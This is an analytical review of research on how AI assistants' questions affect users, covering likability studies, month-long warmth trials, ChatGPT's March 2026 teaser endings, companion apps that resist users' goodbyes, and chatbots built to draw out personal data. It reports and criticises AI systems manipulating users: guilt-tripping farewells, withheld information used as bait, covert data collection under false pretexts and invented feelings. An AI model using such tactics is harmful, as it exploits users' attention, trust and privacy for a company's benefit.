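In the first experiment by Huang and colleagues, 398 strangers chatted by text in pairs for 15 minutes to get to know each other. One person in each pair was secretly told to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. People liked the frequent askers more, by 0.35 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as a small to medium effect. In a second experiment with 338 people, both partners were given such instructions, and the difference was 0.27. The askers did not expect their questions to make any difference.

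Another 612 people read transcripts of the second set of chats. They liked frequent askers no more than people who asked fewer questions, which suggests that asking questions makes someone more likable only to the person being asked. If the same holds for assistants, raters who read a stranger's conversation will underestimate how much the user valued a good follow-up question.

The type of question also mattered, as only follow-up questions predicted liking. When one participant mentioned planning a trip to Canada, the partner followed up by asking, "Have you ever been there before?" When another mentioned working at a dry cleaner's, the partner changed the subject by asking, "What do you like doing for fun?" Research assistants who rated the chats judged people who changed the subject more often to be less responsive. But Huang and colleagues assigned only the number of questions, not the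 type, so likeable people may just ask more follow-ups.

The experiments covered a limited range of question rates. Frequent askers included a question in 39% of their turns in the first experiment and 46% in the second, compared with 100% for an assistant that ends every message with a question. Huang and colleagues suspect that someone who keeps asking questions and reveals nothing eventually becomes annoying, but they did not test this.

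They also analyzed recordings of 110 speed daters. People whose rate of follow-up questions was 8 percentage points higher got about one more offer of a second date per 20 dates. The link was no longer clear after adjusting for how desirable each person was in general, so there is little sign that the same person did better on the dates where they asked more. Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalyzed the recordings and concluded that asking more tended to go with fewer offers, at least for men. The original team replied in *It helps to ask* (2019) that the critique tested the wrong variables. The dispute does not affect the two experiments, which are better evidence about cause.

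A more serious doubt arose when one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, was accused of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who collected their data, the other four stated that she was not involved in collecting data for this paper. They also arranged an independent audit. According to *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025), the audit found several minor reporting errors, none of which changed any conclusion, and no reason to doubt the integrity of the data collection. The audit checked the original data, so it does not show whether the effect would appear again with new participants.

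Some friendly questions backfire. *Boomerasking* (Brooks and Yeomans, 2025) studies people who ask "How was your weekend?", let the other person answer, and then say "Mine was amazing!" The askers think they make a good impression, but others find them insincere and prefer people who talk about themselves without asking first. *To improve your conversation skills, ditch 'boomerasking'* (Young, 2025) reports that over 90% of 302 people surveyed had done this, and over 90% had had it done to them. In live chats between 98 pairs of strangers, people liked a topic less if their partner had boomerasked about it.

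A question shows attention only if the assistant's next reply takes the answer into account. Like a person, an assistant can ask a question and then ignore the answer. Suppose it asks how a race went and the user writes, "I had to stop at 8 km." If it replies, "Running is such a rewarding hobby! What's your next goal?", it ignores the fact that the user had to stop.

### Whether people respond to machines in the same way

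People will confide in a computer under some of the conditions that make them confide in each other. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) identified reciprocity and sequence as factors that affect whether consumers reveal intimate information to a computer. Reciprocity means that the computer offers some information about itself before asking. Sequence is the order of the questions, such as starting with casual ones and moving gradually to intimate ones. A second experiment found that these exchanges could also affect how consumers behaved in later interactions. Moon was writing for marketers, and a company can use these techniques for its own benefit as easily as for the user's.

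Lee and colleagues (2020) followed people who chatted with a bot over several weeks and found that the bot's disclosures about itself encouraged them to disclose more deeply in return. But *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (2026) points out that the findings on such chatbots are mixed. In another study, even deep disclosures by a chatbot did not create intimacy.

The chatbot in Park, Park and Seo's *Self-Disclosing Chatbot* tells students about fictional worries of its own before asking about theirs. Students who used it described the causes of their stress more concretely and made more practical plans for coping than students who used an otherwise identical chatbot that didn't share worries. Both versions asked the same questions, so the improvement came from the disclosures.

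People may benefit from talking about their feelings even when they believe they are talking to a chatbot. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people chat online with a partner they believed was either a person or a chatbot. The researchers explain in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that people who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than people who talked about facts. The benefit was the same whichever partner they thought they had. However, the "chatbot" was actually a person, because the programs of the time could not respond well enough to emotional messages. The experiment therefore tested the effect of people's beliefs about their partner, not a program's ability to listen, and it measured only immediate effects.

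Modern models can respond to what someone has just said, and users seem to value this. *From robots to chatbots* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people preferred a chatbot that tailored its feedback to their messages over one that gave generic replies. They judged a generic reply more harshly when the chatbot was supposed to be an expert.

### What happens over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the largest trial of friendly behavior in a language model, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal activity instead of giving it instructions. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experience, talked about themselves and appeared invested in the user.

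The researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 UK adults to one version each. Participants talked with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional topics or about UK policy. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Figures are in points on scales from 0 to 100, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
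|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared after adjusting for starting levels |
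| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | Compared after adjusting for starting levels |

People enjoyed the warm versions less over time, yet became more reluctant to part with them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. For warm personal conversations compared with cold political ones, the estimate was one more for every 11.

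Some of the sadness may be harmless. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and 93% of them had enjoyed the study. When it ended, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but the warm versions as a group did not clearly receive more goodbyes than the cold ones. The lack of any health benefit is harder to dismiss, since friendships between people usually have one.

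Moderate warmth had the largest effects on enjoyment and attachment, and the warmest version put people off. A developer who chooses a tone by how much users like it would therefore probably settle near the level that also produces the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 fell between the neutral and moderately warm versions. The trial also adds to the problem with single-turn rewards, because ratings from a first session overstate how engaging people will find a warm model a month later. Even an accurate measure of immediate enjoyment would push training toward too much warmth.

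This evidence doesn't show the effect of questions alone, because the warm versions differed from the cold ones in many ways. An assistant can ask "How did the race go?" without claiming to have run a race itself.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied the topic instead of the model's warmth. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Some were given a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life," some were given an impersonal one, and the rest chose their own topics. The personal group ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Both differences faded among people who talked longer each day.

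This does not necessarily contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points, because the two trials compared and measured different things. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with policy debates, and their measure of reliance included acting on the model's advice, which people have more opportunity to do when discussing their own lives. Fang and colleagues compared personal prompts with a free choice of topic, and measured distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. A set topic for reflection may also give a conversation a natural end that open-ended chat lacks.

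In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether talking to one made anybody lonelier.

### Whether an assistant should ask anyway

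Some people want a conversation. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of those had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. If one of them writes "I finished my first 10 km today!" and the assistant replies only with advice on stretching, it has misread the message.

Questions can also help people think. A user who has to explain why they took up running may realize that they wanted an hour away from home more than they wanted to get fit. In the experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner, people benefited more right after talking about feelings than after talking about facts, which gives some support for this kind of question.

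The longer trials make that benefit look short-lived. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, because the personal group did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once. These participants discussed their feelings every weekday because a study paid them to, so the result is weak evidence against asking one question when a user has just brought the subject up. But that would not justify an assistant that asks about the user's feelings every evening.

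Another objection is that the interest is fake. "I'm so excited to hear how it went!" expresses a feeling that a language model may not have. If Huang and colleagues are right that people like askers who seem to care, users may like an assistant for care that does not exist. The pretense can also change what people believe about AI in general. After a month with a warm version, people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and about 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious and have feelings. A single session had no clear effect on the second rating.

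People can benefit from a conversation even when they believe their partner is a program, as participants did in the experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner. This suggests that an assistant has little to lose by being open about what it is. Being open does not excuse inventing feelings, because a person who knows they are talking to a program can still be wrong about whether it missed them. Participants in the month-long trial knew that they were talking to an AI, and their beliefs still shifted.

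It is better for an assistant to leave claims about feelings out of its questions. It can ask "How did the last 2 km go?" without adding the false claim "I've been thinking about your race all day." Of the three parts of responsiveness, it can show understanding by asking about a detail the user mentioned and using the answer. It can treat the news as worthwhile by saying something true about it, for example that 10 km is a long way for a first race. It doesn't have to claim to care. It can be curious in how it behaves, by looking for what it doesn't yet know about the user's story, whatever it does or doesn't feel. If the user asks whether it is really interested, it can say that it is a language model and that nobody knows for certain whether it has anything like interest.

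Critics could respond that any personal question implies interest, because between people it nearly always does. Plain wording reduces that impression but does not remove it. The remaining impression seems acceptable if the user enjoys the conversation and would not feel deceived on learning how the assistant works.

The students gave fuller answers to a chatbot with invented worries, so an honest assistant may get less detailed ones. It could try offering something true first: "Many runners find the last 2 km the hardest. How was it for you?" This gives the user something to respond to without inventing a life for the assistant. Park and colleagues did not compare their chatbot with one that did this, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

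A developer worried about attachment can make an assistant much less warm without losing much. People in the month-long trial found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, and more engaging as the weeks passed. An assistant that occasionally asks a friendly question and otherwise just helps might keep most of what users value, though no trial has yet varied only the questions.

### When a personal question is welcome

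The clearest cue for a personal question is that the user has raised the subject and stayed on it. Personal details alone are weaker evidence. *Personally speaking* (2026) found that people volunteer personal information even to an assistant built for tasks, and that they write more in those conversations and use "I" more often. Some of them are inviting a conversation, but others are only explaining a request. If a user writes "My dad's in hospital and I can't stop thinking about it", the assistant can ask about him. If the message is "My dad's in hospital, so write to the organizers and ask for a refund", the assistant should write the email, perhaps with a kind sentence before it.

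A user's news is another good opportunity to ask a personal question, especially when it comes without a request. A user who writes "I got a place in the marathon!" probably hopes for a reaction, and "Was this your first time applying?" is a natural one. When the same user later pastes in a spreadsheet ten minutes before a meeting, they do not want to discuss the marathon, even if the assistant remembers it.

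The pace of the conversation helps show whether the user is chatting or working. Jokes, digressions and long messages with no instruction suggest that the user has time, while short messages, deadlines and repeated corrections suggest that they don't. An assistant that is unsure can finish the task and then ask one question that is easy to ignore. If the user ignores it, the assistant should not ask again.

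The user's answer to a question is better evidence than any of these cues. Someone who answers "How did it go?" with three paragraphs has shown that they want to talk, and the next question should follow up on what they wrote. If they just say "fine", they probably don't want to discuss it further.

People who come back every evening for company give the strongest cues, but the findings about attachment also matter most for them. An assistant could still ask them questions, choosing ones that lead toward other people in their lives, such as "Who was waiting for you at the finish?"

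## Questions that prolong the conversation or collect data

People tend to answer questions, whether out of curiosity, politeness or the pleasure of talking. A company can use that tendency to lengthen visits or learn about its users, and such questions may be worded just like considerate ones. Their timing is often a better clue to their purpose, because they tend to come after a finished answer, in reply to a goodbye, or in the middle of small talk.

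### The question after a finished answer

PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) gives a typical example, in which ChatGPT finishes an answer and then offers to explain how the networking program Tailscale could work with the reviewer's Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer. One such offer takes a second or two to read, but getting one after every answer becomes tiresome. A complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, compares the habit to scaffolding left standing around a finished building.

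Users may find follow-up offers hard to switch off. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a reporter tried ChatGPT's setting for follow-ups and then the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions", but the offers continued. They stopped when the reporter used the instruction "You should never end a response by asking a question". That rule is much broader than the reporter needed, so a user who adopts it to get fewer offers may also lose clarifying questions such as "Have you had a knee injury?"

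### The teasers of March 2026

In early March 2026, ChatGPT users began complaining about a more manipulative kind of ending to its answers. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a March 7 Reddit discussion in which users compared examples. One had asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy 1970s-style haircut. ChatGPT answered, then said that "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" could ruin the result, especially for that user's hair type, but didn't name the mistake. It offered to tell another user "the one life changing hack you might have missed", and it told a third that there was a foolproof method all the fashion photographers use.

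Some users reported that the promised information didn't exist or that ChatGPT never supplied it. Within two days of the first post, people had written several guides on how to tell ChatGPT not to do this.

The haircut teaser is a statement, which may explain why PCWorld's reviewer, writing on March 11 in the middle of the complaints, was relieved that ChatGPT had stopped ending its replies with questions. The complaints and the review can both be right if statements had replaced the questions. In that case, a test that only counted question marks would have shown an improvement.

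On March 16, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the update as one that "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing", and give three examples: "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Many ordinary offers also begin with "If you want…", so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant to reduce those too. The entry gives no cause for the teasers and no figures on how common they were.

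### The dispute over the cause

MediaCat UK suggested two technical explanations. The complaints coincided with the release of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had promoted as better at long tasks, and a model built for long conversations might also encourage them. Alternatively, testers might have replied more often to messages with hooks, and training might then have unintentionally reinforced the hooks. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because a chatbot that people use more is worth more to advertisers, and about 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment.

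The post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports the most useful public test. GPT-5 models were asked "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times without a system prompt, and none of the replies contained a teaser. The same question had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website.

The author also gave eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic randomly selected requests from Alpaca Eval, a public collection of general requests, again without a system prompt. A language model sorted the 864 replies and flagged three as teasers, but the author read those three and decided that none were. Ordinary offers to do related work were common, though their frequency varied widely by model.

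| Model | Replies | Replies with an ordinary offer | Highest teaser rate compatible with finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 1.8% |
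| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 1.5% |

The last column, calculated from the number of replies, shows the true teaser rate at which a model would still produce no teasers in 5% of samples of that size. For the raking question, this limit is 0.7%, averaged over the models. That question had often produced teasers on the website, so the test probably lacked something that was present there.

The author concluded that the missing element was a system prompt, and gave two further reasons. Teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and later to disappear from all of them. They also disappeared quickly. The author could still get one from the raking question on March 16 but not on March 17. A company can edit a system prompt in minutes and use the same text for several models, while retraining takes longer and changes one model at a time. OpenAI sometimes adjusts ChatGPT's style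 this way. Its January 22 release notes describe a "Personality System Prompt Update" meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the zeros make it look. The author inferred the simultaneous start from the dates of social media posts and called that inference speculative. OpenAI's note of March 16 mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant. More importantly, the author never ran the models with ChatGPT's actual system prompt. The website could have differed from the test in other ways, such as using a different model version or supplying details from earlier chats.

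The author acknowledges that even if a system prompt triggered the teasers, training may have prepared the models to write them. Suppose OpenAI had added an instruction to end with something the user might want next. A model whose training had favored replies that people respond to might turn that into a cliffhanger, while another model might offer a calendar. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3 to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" that interrupt a conversation. The date fits, but no other public evidence connects that change to the teasers. The company could find out by testing the same model with the old and new system prompts, and by testing versions of the model from before and after preference training with the same prompts.

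The ordinary offers appeared without any system prompt, so the models probably learned to make them in training. The rate varies a great deal even within one company. GPT-5.4 mini made offers more than three times as often as GPT-5.3 Chat.

### What OpenAI had promised

Seven months before the complaints, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold users' attention. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. The company also introduced a pop-up for long sessions that asks whether this is a good time for a break, a question meant to shorten the conversation.

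Withholding information about a haircutting mistake conflicts with these aims, and the quick correction is consistent with them. But OpenAI also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that returning shows ChatGPT is useful. People return for other reasons too. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, users grew more reluctant to part with the warm models even as they enjoyed them less.

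OpenAI also argued that its interests match those of its users, since people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. That argument is weaker for advertising revenue, which grows with use whether or not the extra messages help anyone.

### Telling a useful offer from bait

A reasonable defense of closing offers is that a new user may not know that an assistant can turn a running plan into a calendar, adapt it for a treadmill or explain what a tempo run is. Someone who sends a few messages a week has also had little opportunity to discover what the assistant can do. The person who posted the forum complaint concedes that these endings may help less experienced users who do not know how to respond, and asks only for a way to turn them off completely.

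How often people accept an offer doesn't show whether it helped them. Suppose 30% of runners would like a calendar, but only half of those would think to ask for one. The calendar is worth 3 points to anyone who wants it, sending another message subtracts 0.5, and reading a closing line that offers the calendar subtracts 0.1. Without an offer, 15% of runners ask and gain 2.5 points each, an average of about 0.4 over all runners. If the assistant offers the calendar and everyone who wants it accepts, the average is 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.65.

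Suppose instead that the closing line hints at a training mistake every runner should know. Naming the mistake takes no longer to read than the hint, so including it in the answer is worth 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 points to every user. If the assistant only hints at it and 60% of users write back, the average is 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 points. The hint gets twice as many replies as the calendar offer, but it leaves the average user 1.5 points worse off than naming the mistake would.

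An experiment could test whether closing offers of more material help users. It would randomly give users an answer with no offer, the same answer with an offer, or an answer that already includes the extra material, then measure outcomes for all users, including those who ignored the offer. If new users do best with the offer and experienced users do best without it, the assistant should not make offers equally often to both groups. If everyone does best when the material is included, the assistant should include it in the original answer.

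A simpler check is to accept every offer and read what comes next. The offer was probably bait if the promised material doesn't exist, repeats the first answer, or would have fitted there in a sentence. A tester can also compare requests that have a natural next step with requests that don't. If an assistant offers more as often after fully answering "What is the capital of Peru?" as it does after writing a running plan, it is offering out of habit. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of 71% isn't enough to tell whether its offers are bait, habit or useful, because many of the test requests may have had a useful next step.

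### Questions to a user who is leaving

Designers of companion chatbots have long treated longer conversations as a sign of success. Microsoft released one such chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) proposed measuring engagement by the number of conversation-turns per session, with more turns meaning better engagement. XiaoIce's designers averaged this figure over one to six months so that tricks that lengthened a chat but drove users away would count against the chatbot. The paper also noted that adding skills for completing tasks often lowered the figure in the short term, because users finished sooner.

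According to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), the average session in China had reached 23 turns, and the longest had 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, or about one every 15 seconds. The paper presents these numbers as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users in their daily lives. But a 29-hour session could also come from someone who couldn't stop or had nobody else to talk to, and a count of turns can't distinguish between these explanations.

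The conflict is easier to see when a user says goodbye, because the user has stated what they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, begins by measuring how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer collections. Among some of the longest conversations, the share passed 50%.

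The researchers then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, a language model chatted with the app for four exchanges and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the app's reply.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 |
| Talkie | 114 |
| Replika | 62 |
| Character.ai | 53 |
| Chai | 27 |
| Flourish | 0 |

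The first five apps together gave manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 farewells (37.4%). Early coverage, including Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap*, reported 43%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies pressed the user for an answer. De Freitas gave the example "Why? Are you going somewhere?" in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Others hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to suffer from being abandoned, or pretended to hold the user back physically.

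Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion app can let users leave. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Why the other apps behaved as they did is unknown, but De Freitas and his colleagues list training, developers' instructions and accident as possible explanations. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they picked popular characters at random, and some users may want a clingy or melodramatic character. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its engineers had published a method for choosing replies that keep people writing.

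To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, or a more neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
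|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The researchers' headline figure of a 14-fold increase is based on the rise from 0.2 to 3.6 messages. It makes the effect sound larger than it is, because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the teaser kept people chatting for an extra minute and 20 seconds.

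In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote again, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring Jessie as they left. Everyone in the sample who had received the teaser was curious about it, with replies such as "Sure what is it?" In a repeat by the same team with another 1,160 people, the teaser made people more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing. It worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. No independent team appears to have published a repeat.

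These participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have had no pressing reason to leave. A real user with an urgent reason to go would probably ignore the teaser. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find the appeals to guilt much harder to resist than a new user would after 15 minutes.

The teaser kept people longest without making them more likely to want to quit the app. In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas argued that people are bad at detecting this kind of manipulation. In his own data, though, people rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the app. That makes it the most attractive of these tactics for a company that earns money from engagement. Karpas reports that most US bills on chatbot safety require reminders that the user is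 talking to a machine. Such reminders would do little against these tactics, since most users already know that.

General assistants can also produce emotional goodbyes if users provoke them. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes people jokingly telling ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app. ChatGPT replied with farewells that mentioned remembered dates, events and shared habits. One creator captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????" People post the most striking replies, so the trend doesn't show how ChatGPT usually responds or whether anyone stayed because of it. But an assistant with a memory could use the same kinds of details if its developer wanted to make leaving harder.

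### Casual questions that collect data

A question can also serve the company when the user isn't about to leave. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied chatbots designed to draw out personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of four chatbot styles. The first chatted normally, the second openly asked for personal details, the third answered the user's request before asking, and the fourth added sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

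*AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (King's College London, 2025) reports that all three data-seeking styles obtained much more than the ordinary chatbot, up to 12.5 times as much, partly because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for anything. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and mentioned health and income less. A form that invited people to share details in return for a more personal chat is a better comparison. Only 24% of people who saw it disclosed anything, compared with over 90% of those who talked to a data-seeking chatbot. Leaving a box empty is easier than ignoring a question in a conversation, which feels rude.

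Whether people noticed depended on the chatbot's style. Users of the two blunter chatbots thought the chatbots asked for too much and were riskier. One felt "interrogated". Another, who wanted advice on changing jobs, expected questions about skills but was asked for a name and age. This user was in effect checking intuitively for answer dependence, since the name could not have changed the advice.

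The sympathetic chatbot asked for personal data about as often as the blunter ones but drew no complaints of discomfort. People trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and found its questions just as relevant. It collected less data than the blunter chatbots, although the university calls it the most effective. Its data was probably more accurate, because users of the blunter ones more often admitted giving false or incomplete details. Zhan and colleagues could check 41 of those admissions against participants' profiles on the recruitment site or obvious signs in the chat, and 40 were true.

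So people protect themselves when a question seems out of place. In *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025) worked on making such questions seem natural. Their chatbot has to find out a specific fact about the user while chatting about something else. In their example, the topic is fishing and the hidden question is whether the user owns high-end earphones. The chatbot asks what the user does while waiting for a bite, suggests music, and warns that good earphones might fall into the sea. The user replies that they will leave their high-end ones at home.

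In the first 200 of the 650 chats, models and people took turns playing the chatbot. GPT-4o obtained the fact in 82% of its chats, but it did so without an abrupt remark in only 12%, the same rate as people. The researchers then had the models check their drafts for abruptness and stop asking once they had the answer. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 27% of its chats, though the method of judging success had also changed. Outside raters decided which remarks were abrupt. The users played invented characters with nothing private to protect, so real users might be more suspicious.

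The technique is likely to improve. GPT-4o detected 27% of the remarks that people found abrupt, and 87% after training on human ratings. A chatbot could use a model trained this way to filter out the kind of clumsy questions that made users wary in the study by Zhan and colleagues.

Sato and colleagues have helpful uses in mind, such as asking older people about things like their appetite during a pleasant chat and passing the answers to medical staff who look for signs of dementia. A chat about fishing is a kinder way to do this than a questionnaire. But the earphones question would work just as well for an advertiser, and the remark about the sea gives the user a false reason for it. For health screening, the chatbot could tell people at the start that some of its questions are for their doctor, then ask them naturally during the conversation.

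## What users infer from being asked

People assume that anyone who asks a question has a reason, so they guess what it is. A user may do this consciously when a chatbot asks for their name, but when a question seems harmless, people usually guess without noticing. If a friend who is helping with a running plan asks "Which knee was it?", the runner will conclude that the knee matters to the plan, that the friend will use the answer, and that the friend now understands the problem. These conclusions are mostly right about a friend, but an assistant may ask out of habit and then not use the answer. For example, it may mention the left knee in its opening line and still schedule hill sprints for the second week.

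People who answer a friend's question feel that the friend now understands them. This feeling comes from conversational grounding, in which the asker shows that they understood the answer, perhaps by saying "Ah, the left one." According to Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991), the two need to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose before they move on. Language models do less grounding than people. Asking more questions might help with that, but Zheng and colleagues point out that grounding concerns whether the assistant has understood the user, not whether its advice is right. A user who feels understood may see less need to check the advice.

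### Two questions and a planted fault

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people. Each person worked through three of six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Every scenario involved three choices. Each choice had a firm requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week, and left a preference open, such as whether to install it oneself.

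Half the participants received a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered questions about their preferences on two of the three choices. The recommendation had one paragraph for each choice. The researchers took these paragraphs from a stock that language models had written in advance. One of each person's three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. A faulty paragraph might offer a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wished, but with a delivery time of two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the fault by checking the paragraph against them.

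Participants then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request. All the differences in this table are statistically significant.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct ones accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty ones accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Seconds spent reading | 81 | 55 |
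| Seconds spent evaluating | 81 | 60 |
| Confidence in using it unchanged (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Among people who had answered questions, acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct recommendations (15 points) as for faulty ones (13 points), so by this measure they were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

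Whether that is harmful depends on how common and serious the faults are. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty. If only 10% were faulty and acceptance changed by the same amounts, then for every 100 recommendations, people who had answered questions would accept 13.5 more correct ones and 1.3 more faulty ones. The questions would do more good than harm unless accepting a faulty recommendation was more than ten times as harmful as needlessly revising a correct one. A wrong dose of medicine could easily be that harmful, though a late delivery probably wouldn't be.

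Acceptance also depended on where the fault lay. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a fault in a choice the assistant had asked about, and 43% accepted one with a fault in the remaining choice. Among people who had answered no questions, 39% accepted the recommendation, so most of the increase was for choices the questions had covered. People also named the fault less often in their written requests when it was in a choice they had been asked about (23% against 37%). Someone who has said how they want the lock installed may regard everything about installation as settled, including a deadline that the question never mentioned. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants check the parts of their answers related to their questions more thoroughly, since they can identify those parts from the conversation.

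General trust in the assistant did not differ between the groups, but 81% of people who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. Both can be true if people felt surer of this answer without changing their opinion of the assistant. A company that surveyed users only about trust would miss the change in how carefully they checked.

Several other differences pointed the same way but were not significant. People who had answered questions opened the sources behind 37% of recommendations, compared with 46% for the others. They named the planted fault in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38%, and afterwards said they had noticed it in 40%, compared with 50%. The experiment gives good evidence that people who had answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations, but not that they overlooked more faults. Even when people later said they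 had noticed the problem, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases.

### The question or the better answer

The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a personalized answer. When the assistant had not asked about a preference, the researchers chose one of the two options at random. If everyone had a preference on all three choices, a recommendation would match all of them one time in eight without questions, and one time in two after two questions. This better fit could explain much of the rise in acceptance. Requests for something the person would like better also fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%, which is consistent with a better fit.

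The same problem affects the comparison between faults. A faulty paragraph next to a question always followed the person's stated preference, but a faulty paragraph elsewhere would match it only about half the time. People may read a paragraph more closely when it offers them something they don't want, and so also notice the missed deadline.

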